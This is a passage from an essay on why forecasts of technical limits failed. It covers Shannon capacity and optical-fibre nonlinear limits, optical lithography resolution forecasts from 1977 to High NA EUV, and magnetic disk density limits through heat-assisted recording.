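A claimed limit usually fails because the forecaster did not consider a design that beats it. Newcomb, for example, could not have listed every possible wing. Shannon's theorem avoids this problem because it covers every possible code, just as Landauer's principle covers every device that erases a bit.

The theorem also requires few inputs, and engineers can measure them before they build anything. V.34 modems tested the line at the start of a call. Errors in measuring the noise have little effect on the result, because the noise is inside the logarithm. Doubling the noise on the telephone line lowers the capacity by about 3,100 bits per second, or 9 per cent. An error in the bandwidth matters more, because capacity is proportional to bandwidth.

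The formula also assumes, less obviously, that the noise is random, independent of the signal and distributed in a bell curve. For a given power, this kind of independent noise reduces capacity the most, so a channel with any other kind has at least the capacity that the formula gives. The telephone network's rounding errors were determined entirely by the signal and were not random, so a sender who knew the levels could avoid them.

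The theorem does not specify when engineers will approach the limit or what they will need to do so. They took 45 years to get within a decibel of it, and gaining the last fraction of a decibel requires very long blocks. At 33,600 bits per second, a block of ten million bits takes about five minutes to arrive, and the receiver cannot finish decoding it until then. That delay is too long for a telephone call, so a less efficient code with shorter blocks is better.

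### The dispute about optical fibre

Shannon's theory also applies to light in an optical fibre, though researchers disagree about what the limit is there. In his formula, more signal power always increases capacity, but strong light slightly changes how fast light travels through glass, so each signal distorts itself and those at neighbouring wavelengths.

In a common approximation, the distortion grows as the cube of the signal power, P, and the receiver treats it as additional noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is then P/(N + aP³), where N is the power of the ordinary noise and a depends on the fibre and the system. This ratio is highest when the distortion is half as strong as the ordinary noise. Doubling the power from that point reduces the ratio by 40 per cent. The data rate at the peak became known as the nonlinear Shannon limit. Mitra and Stark (2001), in *Nonlinear limits to the information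 capacity of optical fiber communications*, made an early estimate of this kind by relating the fibre to a simpler channel in which the noise multiplies the signal.

Most of these estimates are rates that a particular kind of receiver can achieve, although the name suggests a limit on every receiver. They are therefore lower bounds on the fibre's capacity and cannot show that higher rates are impossible. The distortion is determined by the signals and the properties of the glass, so a receiver with enough information can remove part of it. Much of the distortion also changes only slowly from one symbol to the next. *New Bounds on the Capacity of Fiber-Optics Communications* (2013) used this to raise the peak by about 0.7 bits per second per hertz for each of the light's two polarisations, or to allow a link almost twice as long at the same rate. *New Lower Bounds on the Capacity of Optical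 Fiber Channels* (2021) improved on earlier estimates by optimising both the signals and their detection.

Even the fall in capacity beyond the peak depends on how the system is operated. *Conditions for a Monotonic Channel Capacity* (2012) proves that, for a broad class of channels, capacity never decreases as the permitted power increases, intuitively because a transmitter need not use all the power it is allowed.

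*Upper Bound on the Capacity of a Cascade* (2015) models a fibre as a chain of short sections that each add distortion and noise, and shows that its capacity per hertz is at most log₂(1 + S/N), Shannon's original formula for a channel without distortion. The fibre's capacity therefore lies between the best rate shown to be achievable and this bound. The nonlinear Shannon limit is an engineering limit because it applies only to receivers that treat distortion as noise.

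Better receivers still would not make fibre much faster, as *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands* (2015) argues. Even without distortion, capacity grows only with the logarithm of signal power, so going from 10 to 20 bits per second per hertz takes about 1,000 times the power. In a network, neighbouring signals may also come from different places and leave for different destinations, so a receiver often lacks the information to remove the distortion they cause.

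### More bandwidth and more cores

Capacity grows much faster with more bandwidth or more parallel paths than with more power. Suppose a channel has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, which allows about 10 bits per second per hertz. Splitting the same power equally between two such channels gives each a ratio of 500, and together they carry about 18.

Commercial systems use up to about 10 trillion hertz of the spectrum that a fibre can carry. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) and its partners used 42.4 trillion, with new amplifiers for the additional wavelengths. NICT's *World Record* (2026) reports that they sent 450 terabits (trillion bits) per second through 39 km of ordinary fibre already installed in London. The rate is an estimate that assumes an ideal error-correcting code, but real codes now come so close to the limit that the assumption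 makes little difference. The data rate was 12 per cent higher than NICT's 2024 record of 402 terabits per second and the bandwidth was 13 per cent higher, so the signal carried no more data per hertz. The 2025 record of 430 terabits per second came partly from using the spectrum more efficiently, according to ACS's *new internet speed record hits 430tbps over fibre*.

Other teams put several light-carrying cores in one fibre. In 2025 NICT and Sumitomo Electric sent 1.02 petabits (1,020 terabits) per second over 1,808 km through 19 cores. In October 2026 a Chinese team sent a total of 3.2 petabits per second across both directions over 10.3 km through 24 cores, a record for real-time transmission (TechSpot, *Researchers set a real-time fiber record*, 2026). This is well below the 22.9 petabits per second in NICT's *World Record Optical Fiber Transmission Capacity Doubles to 22.9 Petabits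 per Second* (2023), but the Chinese system used commercial transceiver modules.

An engineer on the Chinese project compared the result with a ceiling of about 100 terabits per second for an ordinary single-core fibre, according to 周 (2026), in *我国团队创造世界最大单纤双向实时光传输容量纪录*. That ceiling applies to the two wavelength bands that commercial systems normally use, and corresponds to about 10 bits per second per hertz across 10 trillion hertz. The London test, which used five bands, had carried more than four times as much through one core.

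The limit assumes that light travels through glass. In hollow-core fibre, most of the light travels through gas, which distorts it far less, so the signal can be stronger. *China just sent 51.3 Tb/s through hollow fiber without boosters* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a test over 206 km with no amplifiers along the way. *Chinese researchers send world-record bidirectional data transmission over 626 miles* (TechRadar) reports a later test that carried 64 terabits per second over about 1,000 km.

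## Chip lithography: a limit forecast again and again

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography. Physics limits how fine a pattern a given kind of light can print, and the formula for that limit has held up as well as Shannon's. From the late 1970s onwards, engineers used the formula to forecast the end of optical lithography, but for decades their forecasts were wrong.

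### How light prints a circuit

A chipmaker coats a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical called the resist. A machine shines light through a mask, a template of the circuit, and lenses or mirrors project the mask's image onto the resist. A chemical developer washes away the exposed parts, and the remaining pattern determines where the next step adds or removes material. According to Henderson, a chip in the early 1990s could need up to twenty rounds of this process, each precisely lined up with the one before. The machines of the late 1960s printed features 10 to 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. Smaller features make chips faster, cooler and cheaper.

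The limit comes from diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through narrow openings. A field guide chapter, *Depth of Focus*, derives it from a mask of equal lines and spaces. The mask splits the light into several beams. One goes straight on, and the nearest beam on either side leaves at an angle θ, where sin θ = λ/p. Here λ is the wavelength and p is the pitch, the distance from one line to the next. A finer pattern sends these side beams at a wider angle. The straight beam alone would light the resist evenly, so the lens has to catch at least two beams to form an image of the lines.

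The numerical aperture of a lens, NA, measures how wide an angle it can catch. It is the sine of that angle times the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer, which is 1 for air. If the light reaches the mask head-on, the side beams only just enter the lens when λ/p = NA. The smallest pitch is then λ/NA, and each line is half as wide, at 0.5 × λ/NA. Other kinds of illumination, mask and resist change the 0.5, so engineers replace it with a factor k₁:

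resolution = k₁ × λ / NA.

Resolution here means the width of the smallest printable feature, so a lower number is better.

The wafer also has to be in focus. If it is out of place by a distance d, the side beams get out of step with the straight beam by about ½ × d × sin²θ, and the pattern fades. For the finest lines the lens can print, sin θ equals NA in air, so the usable range is

depth of focus = k₂ × λ / NA²,

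where k₂ is another factor that depends on the process. If the wafer's surface is more uneven than this, part of the pattern will be blurred.

Doubling the numerical aperture halves the size of the smallest feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. Halving the wavelength halves both the feature size and the depth of focus, so forecasters paid most attention to the wavelength.

### The forecast of the late 1970s

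Henderson dates the first confident forecasts of a limit to 1977 and reconstructs the reasoning behind them. Engineers took k₁ to be about 1 and k₂ to be 0.5. Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, as a margin for error. Combining these requirements gives

0.5 × λ / NA² = 3 × λ / NA.

The wavelength cancels, leaving a maximum NA of 0.5/3, or 0.167. At that aperture, the smallest feature is six wavelengths wide. Machines at the time used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres (thousandths of a micrometre), so they could print features of about 2.6 micrometres. Experts thought it would be difficult to use wavelengths below about 240 nanometres, which put the final limit at 1.44 micrometres. They expected X-rays or electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths, to take over before the end of the 1980s.

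A second reason to believe in 0.167 was that the leading machines focused light with curved mirrors, which were very hard to make with a larger aperture. Having two separate arguments for the same number probably made it look more secure than it was, since both relied on the practice of the day.

The forecast was also sensitive to its inputs. If chipmakers want a depth of focus r times the resolution, eliminating NA from the two formulas gives

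smallest feature = r × k₁² × λ / k₂.

If r is three times too high, the limit is also three times too high, and an error in k₁ is squared. Shannon's formula is much less sensitive to errors in the noise estimate.

### How the assumptions fell

Henderson studied the companies that built the machines. Between March 1987 and May 1988 she interviewed more than a hundred people, and she collected costs and sales for every product development project from 1962, when work on the first commercial machine began, to 1986. She then sent draft histories to the interviewees to correct. One of her charts compares the limits experts predicted with the performance machines reached, and the predictions were consistently wrong. The trade press had said much the same as the experts at the time, which matters because people interviewed ten years after a forecast may remember it with hindsight. In 1982, for example,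 one magazine called X-ray lithography "Optical's Heir".

The assumption about mirrors failed first. In 1978 manufacturers introduced machines with refractive lenses, which bend light instead of reflecting it and can have larger apertures. In the early 1980s Nikon and Canon, which had long experience in optics, entered the industry and made a series of advances in lens design, which experts had still considered a mature science with little left to gain. Their Western rivals took some years to catch up.

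These larger lenses would have been of little use if chipmakers had still required a depth of focus three times the resolution. As the machines approached their supposed limit, chipmakers put more and more time into managing focus, and the leading ones learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution. That allows an NA of 0.5 and lowers the limit at a wavelength of 240 nanometres to 0.48 micrometres.

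Better resists, tighter control of production and more accurate alignment also lowered k₁, to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 or less in research. The table applies these changes one after another to the forecasters' wavelength of 240 nanometres.

| Assumptions | NA | k₁ | Smallest feature (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of focus three times the resolution | 0.167 | 1 | 1.44 |
| Depth of focus equal to the resolution | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 |
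| The same lens, with k₁ as in factories | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| The same lens, with k₁ as in research | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The limit falls by a factor of six without any change in wavelength, although the forecasters had thought a shorter wavelength was the only practical way to improve. Henderson concludes that a technology's limits depend on its components, its users and the technologies around it as well as physics, and that they are partly socially constructed.

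### X-rays and electron beams

The rival technologies had better resolution from the start. *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* (Pease, 2005) reports that researchers drew lines less than 100 nanometres wide with an electron beam in 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature three years later. But electron beams were slow, because they write a pattern piece by piece, while a flash of light prints a large area at once. They became a standard tool for making masks, where speed matters less because one mask can print many wafers.

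X-rays could expose a whole pattern at once, but the masks were a problem. The X-ray machines had no lens to shrink the image, so the pattern on the mask had to be as fine as the one on the chip. The pattern on an optical mask was typically five times larger than the one on the chip. X-rays also pass through the materials used in optical masks, and the masks that could stop them were fragile. According to Henderson, sufficiently powerful X-ray sources were almost prohibitively expensive.

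Meanwhile, optical lithography kept improving. Engineers had designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres. By 1994, an X-ray machine would have needed to print features as small as about 0.1 micrometres to replace the optical machines.

Henderson reports that IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. For comparison, a new chip factory cost about two billion in the mid-1990s. The forecast doesn't deserve all the blame for this spending, since a large chipmaker might reasonably pay to develop an alternative in case light did reach its limit. But Pease writes that chipmakers started their X-ray and electron-beam programmes mainly for the better resolution, which was worth little as long as light could print the features they needed. He concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

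A Bell Labs paper, *Limits of Lithography* (2001), attributes the failure of optical lithography's rivals largely to cost. Making another small improvement to optical machines had always been cheaper than replacing them.

### The limit moves to 0.2 micrometres

By 1994 experts had revised their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 micrometres. At the industry's rate of progress, this meant chipmakers would have to replace optical lithography in their most advanced work within three or four years.

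Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, took a similar view. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, a 1995 speech to lithographers, he said of sizes below 0.18 micrometres: "I do not see any way that conventional optics carries us any further." He admitted that "some of us" had said the same about one micrometre, but he thought this obstacle was more fundamental because almost everything absorbs the shorter wavelengths that the industry would need.

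By 2000, factories were routinely making chips with 180-nanometre features, narrower than the 248-nanometre wavelength of the light that printed them. Within a few years, they were using conventional optics to print features well below Moore's limit.

In 1987, when production machines resolved about 0.75 micrometres, the lithography engineer Burn Lin wrote that 0.18 was "not impossible". Twenty years later, *Marching of the microlithography horses* (2007) called this forecast aggressive for its time but still too pessimistic. Lin had not anticipated chemical-mechanical polishing, in which a slurry of fine particles grinds the wafer flat between steps. A flatter wafer needs less depth of focus, so chipmakers could use lenses with larger apertures.

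Wafers became much flatter. The forecast of 1.44 micrometres came with a depth of focus of 4.3 micrometres. If k₂ is still 0.5, the most advanced machines of 2026 have a depth of focus of roughly 0.02 micrometres, about 200 times less. The 3:1 ratio mostly described how well chipmakers of the 1970s could control their wafers, although it had looked like a rule about optics.

### Water instead of a new wavelength

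Around 2000, the most advanced light source being developed for factories was a laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the industry planned to follow it with one of 157. Burggraaf (1999), in *Optical lithography to 2000 and beyond*, saw indications that optical lithography could get that far. A few years later, Hogan quoted Tony Yen of the research consortium Sematech in the magazine Photonics Spectra. Yen expected 157-nanometre lasers to be the state of the art by the end of 2005.

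The predicted move to 157-nanometre light never happened. Ordinary lens glass absorbs light at that wavelength, so lens makers turned to calcium fluoride crystals. *A roadmap for optical lithography*, in Optics & Photonics News, attributes the end of the effort, after about six years, to several problems with materials and to the economics of growing crystals. This time the forecasters had been too optimistic, but again the formula was not at fault, because it covers only what the light can print and not the price of the lens.

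Chipmakers instead filled the gap between the lens and the wafer with water. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 for 193-nanometre light, which shortens the wavelength there to 193/1.44, or 134 nanometres, less than the 157 nanometres the industry had been struggling to reach. In the formula, the wavelength stays at 193 nanometres and the refractive index raises the numerical aperture (NA). According to Lin (2006), in *Optical lithography*, machines without water had reached an NA of 0.93 at most. The NA can never exceed 1 in air, but it reached 1.35 with water.

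Microscopists had put liquid under their lenses for years. *Immersion lithography* (2008) recounts that engineers had suggested doing the same in lithography several times since the 1980s, but by the end of the 1990s they had almost forgotten the idea because other technologies looked more promising. It was so normal to assume that air would fill the gap between lens and wafer that hardly anyone noticed the assumption. Switkes and Rothschild revived the idea of using liquid in 2001, at first for 157-nanometre light. The next year the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC proposed it for 193-nanometre light, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *ArF immersion scanner*.

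### The floor under a single exposure

One part of the formula has a hard limit. When light hits the mask head-on, the straight beam passes through the middle of the lens and the side beams pass near its edges. If the light arrives at a slant, the straight beam can enter at one edge of the lens and a side beam at the opposite edge. The lens can then catch beams twice as far apart, so the smallest pitch is λ/(2 × NA) and each line is half that wide, or 0.25 × λ/NA.

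If the pattern is any finer, two neighbouring beams cannot both fit through the lens, so no image of the lines forms. The explainer *CD = k1 • λ / NA* from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for these machines, therefore gives 0.25 as the physical limit of k₁. This limit follows from the geometry of the beams and is the same for every lens, mask and ordinary resist, whereas the earlier values of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 described the state of the art.

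With k₁ at 0.25, the narrowest line in a dense pattern depends only on the wavelength and the numerical aperture:

| Light | NA | Narrowest line in one exposure (nanometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 193 nm, air | 0.93 | 52 |
| 157 nm, air | 0.93 | 42 |
| 193 nm, water | 1.35 | 36 |
| 13.5 nm, vacuum | 0.33 | 10 |
| 13.5 nm, vacuum | 0.55 | 6 |

The best water-immersion machines print lines of 38 nanometres in a single exposure. This is within about 6 per cent of the lower limit for these machines, which nobody has beaten.

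The same calculation was possible in 1977. At a wavelength of 240 nanometres in air, where NA cannot exceed 1, the floor is 60 nanometres, so the forecast of 1,440 was 24 times too high. Calculating the floor would have shown that diffraction was not about to stop the industry. The floor would still have been a poor forecast of what factories could do in the 1980s, because nobody then knew how to build lenses or flatten wafers well enough to reach it.

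The floor applies to the spacing between lines, not to the width of a single line. The electrical engineer Eli Yablonovitch told Hogan that people had misinterpreted the resolution formula, which he called "a limit on density". At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Mike Fritze had printed a single line 9 nanometres wide with 248-nanometre light. Interference produces a narrow dark line in the resist, and etching can then thin it further. A narrower line is useful for the part of a transistor that determines its speed, but it does not fit more transistors onto the chip.

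Chipmakers pack lines more densely by using several exposures. They put every second line on one mask and the rest on another, so each exposure stays above the floor while the finished pattern has half the pitch. Two exposures in the same ordinary resist would add up to a blur, so chipmakers usually etch the first pattern before printing the second. With 193-nanometre light and water, two rounds can in principle produce lines of 18 nanometres, and four rounds can produce lines of 9.

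Each extra round requires another expensive mask and another pass through the machine, and any misalignment between rounds can ruin the chip. Export controls have kept Chinese chipmakers from buying the newest kind of machine since 2019, so they make their advanced chips with extra rounds. *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* (박 and 황, 2026) reports that the added steps take longer and make it harder to raise the share of working chips.

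The floor is therefore a physical limit on what one exposure at a given wavelength can do. For forecasting chip density, it is an engineering limit, because chipmakers can get past it by exposing the wafer more than once or using a different wavelength.

### Extreme ultraviolet light

The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of 193 nanometres. Moore was right that such light would be hard to use. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections less than 3 per cent is left, so the source has to be extremely bright.

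Sematech was aiming for a first application of EUV in 2007, and Yen told Hogan that it might slip to 2008 or 2009, but chipmakers did not begin volume production until around 2019. In 2005 Pease, who classed EUV as a form of X-ray lithography, called it irrational to keep pursuing it. He saw no prospect of anything displacing the existing optical methods in mainstream production within ten years, and he was right about that period, although chipmakers did adopt EUV later.

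Chipmakers could also lose customers by staying with the older technology for too long. Intel continued with 193-nanometre light while TSMC moved to EUV, and Techzine's *ASML expects first High NA EUV based chips within a few months* describes how Intel got stuck on an older process as TSMC won over its customers. A chipmaker that had concluded from the X-ray episode that it should always stay with the older machines would have made the same mistake in the 2010s.

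The first generation of EUV machines has an NA of 0.33. LaPedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that the second generation, called High NA, has an NA of 0.55 and prints features of 8 nanometres, 1.7 times smaller than the first generation's. That corresponds to a k₁ of about 0.33, which is 1.3 times the single-exposure floor.

High NA reached volume production in 2026. In July, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was shipping laptop processors with some layers printed on High NA machines. The Next Web's *ASML's $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors* points out that Intel can print the same layers on older EUV machines with matching yields, so the processor does not need High NA. Huang's *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will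 be the pacemaker* (2026) reports that ten High NA systems were operating at four customers by September.

Other chipmakers are following more slowly. Samsung and SK hynix plan to use High NA for memory chips in 2028. *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that TSMC, the largest maker of chips for other companies, has committed to it from 2030, after years of publicly playing down its near-term value. With today's masks, a High NA machine prints a smaller area per exposure than older machines do, so large chips may have to be stitched together from two exposures. ASML and TSMC want to solve this with masks twice as long. The targets are a pilot line in 2031 and production in 2033 (ASML, 2026).

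Most production still relies on older machines. An analyst quoted by LaPedus expected that in 2026 ASML would have capacity for about 65 EUV systems with an NA of 0.33, and demand for 130 immersion systems, which use 193-nanometre light. Immersion systems are a form of optical lithography, the technology that experts in 1977 expected to lose its place by 1990.

According to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*, ASML proposes to follow High NA with an NA above 0.75. At 0.75, the resolution limit for a single exposure would be 4.5 nanometres, and the depth of focus would be about 12 nanometres with k₂ at 0.5.

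For now, cost is holding back High NA more than diffraction is. A High NA machine sells for about 400 million dollars, and TSMC gave the price as its reason for waiting. According to Moore, a piece of production equipment cost about 12,000 dollars when Intel started in 1968, and in 1995 he expected the figure to reach 12 million within a couple of years. In the speech where he put the limit of conventional optics at 0.18 micrometres, he also said he was coming to believe that "financial realities" would control the rate of progress, and this second prediction has held up much better.

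## Magnetic disks: two limits, one assumed and one physical

A hard disk drive stores data on spinning disks coated with a thin magnetic film. A head flies just above each surface. It writes a bit by magnetising a tiny patch of the film in one of two directions, and reads the bit by sensing the patch's direction. The patches lie along circular tracks, so the areal density, or number of bits per square inch, is the number of bits per inch of track times the number of tracks per inch. Disk storage became much cheaper mainly because rising density let a drive with the same number of parts hold more data.

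Engineers have forecast the end of this rise several times. *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (Thompson and Best, 2000) lists three earlier predictions of the maximum density, at 2, 7 and 130 million bits per square inch. By 2000 the best drives had reached nearly a hundred times the highest of these figures. Thompson and Best, who worked at IBM, call such predictions "dismal failures" and say all three rested on perceived engineering limits. The best-documented limit of this kind concerned the size of the head.

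### How small a ferrite head could be

In the 1970s most drives had heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, which manufacturers ground to shape and wound with copper wire. The disks were coated with iron oxide particles. Smaller bits needed smaller and more precise heads, and engineers expected that they would soon be unable to grind ferrite any finer. They planned to replace ferrite heads with thin-film heads, which are built up from layers of metal using the same lithography as computer chips.

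In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), Clayton Christensen compared the densities at which different firms gave up the same conventional technology. He drew on the published specifications of each manufacturer's drives and on interviews with people in the industry. If ferrite and oxide had a natural ceiling, the firms should have given them up at about the same density.

Disk manufacturers abandoned ferrite and oxide technology at very different densities. IBM left it in 1979 at 3.5 million bits per square inch. Hitachi reached 27 million and Fujitsu 30 million before switching, about eight times IBM's density, or three more doublings. Control Data and Fujitsu each used conventional parts to roughly triple the density at which they had planned to stop.

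Switching early did not reliably bring higher density either. Of 15 firms that introduced thin-film heads, only 5 beat the best conventional drives with their first thin-film model. Christensen concluded that firms that switched aggressively to new components gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones.

### Whether the forecast caused the plateau

Christensen suggested that forecasting a technology's maturity can cause the lack of progress the forecast predicts. A firm that expects its current heads to stop improving moves its engineers to the new kind. The current heads then stop improving because fewer people are working on them. The firm's record shows the flattening of an S-curve, so its managers have no reason to doubt the forecast.

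Hitachi and Fujitsu went far beyond IBM's 3.5 million bits per square inch with ferrite, so no property of ferrite kept IBM at that density. Control Data and Fujitsu also each exceeded their own planned stopping points. Differences in skill between companies cannot explain this, because each firm is compared with its own plan.

The case that forecasting caused the plateau is weaker. Nobody can observe what IBM would have achieved if its engineers had stayed with ferrite. Hitachi and Fujitsu also reached their highest densities years later, with the help of better electronics and more accurate positioning, so some of their lead may have come from improvements that IBM did not have in 1979. IBM may also have known that ferrite could be improved further and still judged that thin-film heads were a better use of its engineers.

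The data also do not show where ferrite's real limit was. All the firms eventually left the technology, and 30 million bits per square inch is only the highest density that any of them reached before leaving. The comparison of first models also does not show that switching was a mistake, because a new component often starts out behind a mature one.

Manufacturers then replaced the oxide coating with a metal film and adopted more sensitive heads. From 1991 density grew by about 60 per cent a year, or tenfold every five years. Thompson and Best attribute this growth partly to a new IBM head and partly to stronger competition. They also say the whole industry might have moved more slowly if IBM had not decided to compete mainly through technology. So even the trend that forecasters extrapolated depended on how hard firms tried.

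### Heat and small grains

Bits also have a physical limit. The metal film consists of separate magnetic grains, each roughly ten nanometres across in 2000, and every bit covers many of them. Each grain's magnetisation points one way or the other along a preferred axis. To reverse, it has to turn through directions of higher energy. The height of this energy barrier is KV, where V is the grain's volume and K, the anisotropy constant, measures how strongly each unit of volume holds its direction.

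Heat constantly jostles the magnetisation. At temperature T the typical thermal energy is kT, and the chance that one random jostle supplies at least the energy KV is about e^(−KV/kT). If a jostle comes once every t₀ seconds, the grain keeps its direction for an average time of

lifetime = t₀ × e^(KV/kT).

*New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (2012) gives between a billion and a trillion attempts per second. With a billion, t₀ is one nanosecond, and the lifetimes are:

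| KV/kT | Average time before the grain flips |
|---|---|
| 25 | 72 seconds |
| 30 | 3 hours |
| 35 | 18 days |
| 40 | 7 years |
| 60 | 3.6 billion years |

Any grain that must hold its direction for about ten years therefore needs a barrier of about 40 kT, whatever its material. This physical limit, called the superparamagnetic limit, depends very little on the uncertain inputs. Assuming a trillion attempts per second raises the required ratio of barrier to kT by only 7. Cutting the storage time from ten years to one day lowers it from 40 to 32, so a manufacturer would gain little by selling a drive that kept data for a shorter time.

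Bits can become unstable within a single generation of drives. If engineers halve every dimension, density goes up fourfold, but the volume of each grain falls to an eighth, and so does the ratio of its magnetic energy barrier to thermal energy. A grain with a ratio of 240 would keep its magnetization for longer than the age of the universe, but at the new ratio of 30 it keeps it for three hours.

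Designers usually require an average ratio of at least 60. *The thermodynamic limits of magnetic recording* (Richter, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2012) explains that the margin allows for stray magnetic fields and other factors. Grains also vary in size, so in a film with an average ratio of 60, a grain with two thirds of the average volume has a ratio of 40, and one with half the average volume has 30. In *Thermal effect limits in ultrahigh-density magnetic recording*, Weller and Moser (1999) report that recorded signals began to decay at ratios of about 35, and that the required ratio rises with the spread of grain sizes.

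### The 1997 estimate

The formula sets a minimum volume for a grain of a given material. To get a density from this volume, a forecaster also has to assume how strongly the material can hold its direction of magnetisation, how thick the film is and how many grains a bit needs. Charap, Lu and He (1997), in *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities*, estimated the density by simulating longitudinal recording, the standard method of the time, in which the magnetisation lies in the plane of the disk. Their upper bound was about 36 gigabits (billion bits) per square inch, which later papers often round to 40.

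Their abstract states the main assumptions. Available heads could produce only a limited field, which ruled out materials that were too hard to magnetise. Bits had to contain enough grains for an acceptable signal-to-noise ratio, because the border between two bits follows the irregular edges of the grains. Charap and colleagues also assumed that heads could resolve bits of the required size. That assumption was generous, but the first two described the practice of the 1990s, so the result was an upper bound only for drives that followed it.

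A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. Thompson and Best put the smallest stable grain at about ten nanometres across and the number of grains per bit at a few hundred. A round grain of that diameter covers about 79 square nanometres, so a bit made of 200 grains covers about 15,700. About 41 billion such bits fit in a square inch.

Thompson and Best also expected trouble at about this density, but they worked out which assumptions engineers could relax. Materials could become two to four times harder to switch before heads could no longer write on them. Bits at the time were about 16 times as wide as they were long, and squarer bits would produce less noise with the same grains, because the noise comes mostly from the edges. Better error-correcting codes could double the density again. They thought these changes together would take conventional recording to 100 or 200 gigabits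 per square inch.

Products soon passed the 1997 figure without a change in the basic method. *Advanced magnetic recording media for high-density data storage* (Fullerton, Margulies and colleagues, 2001) reported that they had reached about 25 gigabits per square inch and that density was growing by more than 100 per cent a year. Science News later reported products using longitudinal recording at 60 gigabits per square inch and a Seagate laboratory demonstration at 100.

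One of the improvements came from IBM, where Fullerton and colleagues worked. Sharp borders between bits require a magnetically thin film, but physically thinning the film makes its grains small and unstable. IBM put two magnetic layers on the disk, separated by a layer of the metal ruthenium three atoms thick. The ruthenium makes the magnetic layers point in opposite directions, so their fields partly cancel. The head detects only the difference, as if the film were thin, while the grains keep enough volume to stay stable.

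By 2011 drives had exceeded the 1997 bound by more than a factor of ten. *Thermally induced error* (Evans, Chantrell and colleagues, 2011) attributes this to advances outside magnetism that Charap and colleagues had not anticipated, including error correction and the actuators that position the head. A drop in the number of grains per bit supports this explanation. According to Richter and colleagues, the number had fallen to between 10 and 20 by 2012. With 15 grains per bit and the same grain size as above, the rough calculation gives about 550 gigabits per square inch instead of 41.

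Actuators mattered because they allowed narrower tracks. Trantham's *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (2026) lists a typical bit as 803 nanometres wide and 80 long at 10 gigabits per square inch, and 51 wide and 13 long at one terabit (1,000 gigabits) per square inch. Bits became about 16 times narrower but only about 6 times shorter.

### Perpendicular recording

The next change was perpendicular recording, in which the magnetisation points up or down through the film instead of lying flat. A soft magnetic layer under the film guides the head's field straight down through the grains and back. This strengthens the field on the grains, so engineers can use a material with a higher K and still write on it. The film can also be thicker, which gives each grain more volume without using more of the surface. Both changes raise KV for a grain of a given width, while the exponential formula stays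 the same.

Researchers had known about perpendicular recording for decades. In 2000 Thompson and Best thought it might increase density by a further factor of two to four, but they said enthusiasts had spent millions of dollars on it and produced little except technical papers and doctoral theses. They warned that switching to it would cause "a fatal delay" for any manufacturer, because density was doubling every 18 months. These obstacles of timing and cost mattered less once longitudinal recording became harder to improve. Perpendicular drives went on sale in 2005.

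The new ceiling came from the write head. The best iron-cobalt alloys for its tip have a maximum magnetisation of about 2.35 tesla, which limits the field it can apply. Engineers call the resulting conflict the trilemma of magnetic recording. Reducing noise at higher density requires smaller grains, which need a higher K to stay stable, and a higher K needs a stronger field to write. *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014) reported that people in the field widely expected perpendicular recording to reach its limit at about one terabit per square inch or slightly above. *Impact of intergrain spin transfer torques due to huge thermal gradients* (2017) described perpendicular drives as approaching that density.

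Some experts had taken such densities seriously even when 40 gigabits was the commonly cited limit. *The Feasibility of Magnetic Recording at 1 Terabit per Square Inch* (2000), like Charap and colleagues, treated thermal stability as the key constraint, but it examined densities more than 25 times higher.

### Writing on a hot disk

The trilemma rests on the assumption that a drive writes and stores a bit at the same temperature. Heat-assisted magnetic recording drops this assumption. For a few nanoseconds, a laser in the head heats a tiny spot on the disk almost to the Curie temperature, at which the material loses its magnetisation. This lowers the anisotropy enough for an ordinary head to set the direction of the grains. As the spot cools, the anisotropy recovers and locks the bit in. *Electrically controlled Heat Assisted Magnetic Recording in Intercalated 2D Magnets* (2026) notes that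 microwaves can also supply the extra energy, but that heat has been more widely adopted.

The usual material is an alloy of iron and platinum. Reversing its grains when they are cold takes a field of about 14 tesla, far beyond any recording head. But its K is so high that a cube about 3.3 nanometres on a side has a stability ratio of 60 at room temperature. Richter and colleagues calculate that a head with a field of 2 tesla could write on this alloy at about 744 kelvin (471°C), which is 99.2 per cent of its Curie temperature.

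Heating creates a new problem, because the thermal energy that makes writing possible also causes errors. A grain in the head's field has less energy if it points the right way, and the difference between right and wrong is twice its magnetic energy in the field. Let x be that magnetic energy divided by kT. If the grain has time to reach thermal equilibrium, the odds that it points the right way are e^(2x) to 1, so

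error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2x)).

With conventional writing and a stability ratio of 60, x is 120 and such errors practically never happen. Writing with heat lowers x in three ways. A material that is seven times harder to write on allows grains with a seventh of the volume, which divides x by 7. Near the Curie temperature the magnetisation is about seven times weaker, which divides x by 7 again. The temperature is also 2.5 times higher, which divides x by 2.5. Together these bring x to slightly less than 1 and the error rate to about one in eight.

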